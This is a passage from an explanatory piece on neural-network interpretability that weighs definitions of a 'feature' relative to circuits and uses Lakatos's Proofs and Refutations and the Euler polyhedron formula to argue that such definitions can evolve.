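The intermediate view fits the table best because it allows the same square to be one unit for one circuit and two for another. Under this view, we can't count the features in a subspace until we say which circuits we mean, and researchers seldom know all of them. The view also needs a limit, because if every direction that something reads is a feature, each neuron could add a feature of its own, and the list would be no simpler than the network. Requiring a feature to shorten a correct description of the circuits provides that limit, since a direction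 that only one neuron reads usually doesn't shorten it.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the definitions are still developing. In the Anthropic update, Olah wrote that he was not at all confident that any of his definitions would last, and that definitions "can and should change" during research. He recommended Imre Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*, in which a teacher and students discuss the formula corners − edges + faces = 2 for solids with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The students could save the formula by refusing to call the frame a proper solid, but they learn more by working out that the formula fails because the frame has a hole.

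The square of seasons could play a similar role here. Researchers could look for a definition that accounts for what the network does with the points, rather than insisting that the square is two features or adding an exception for cycles.
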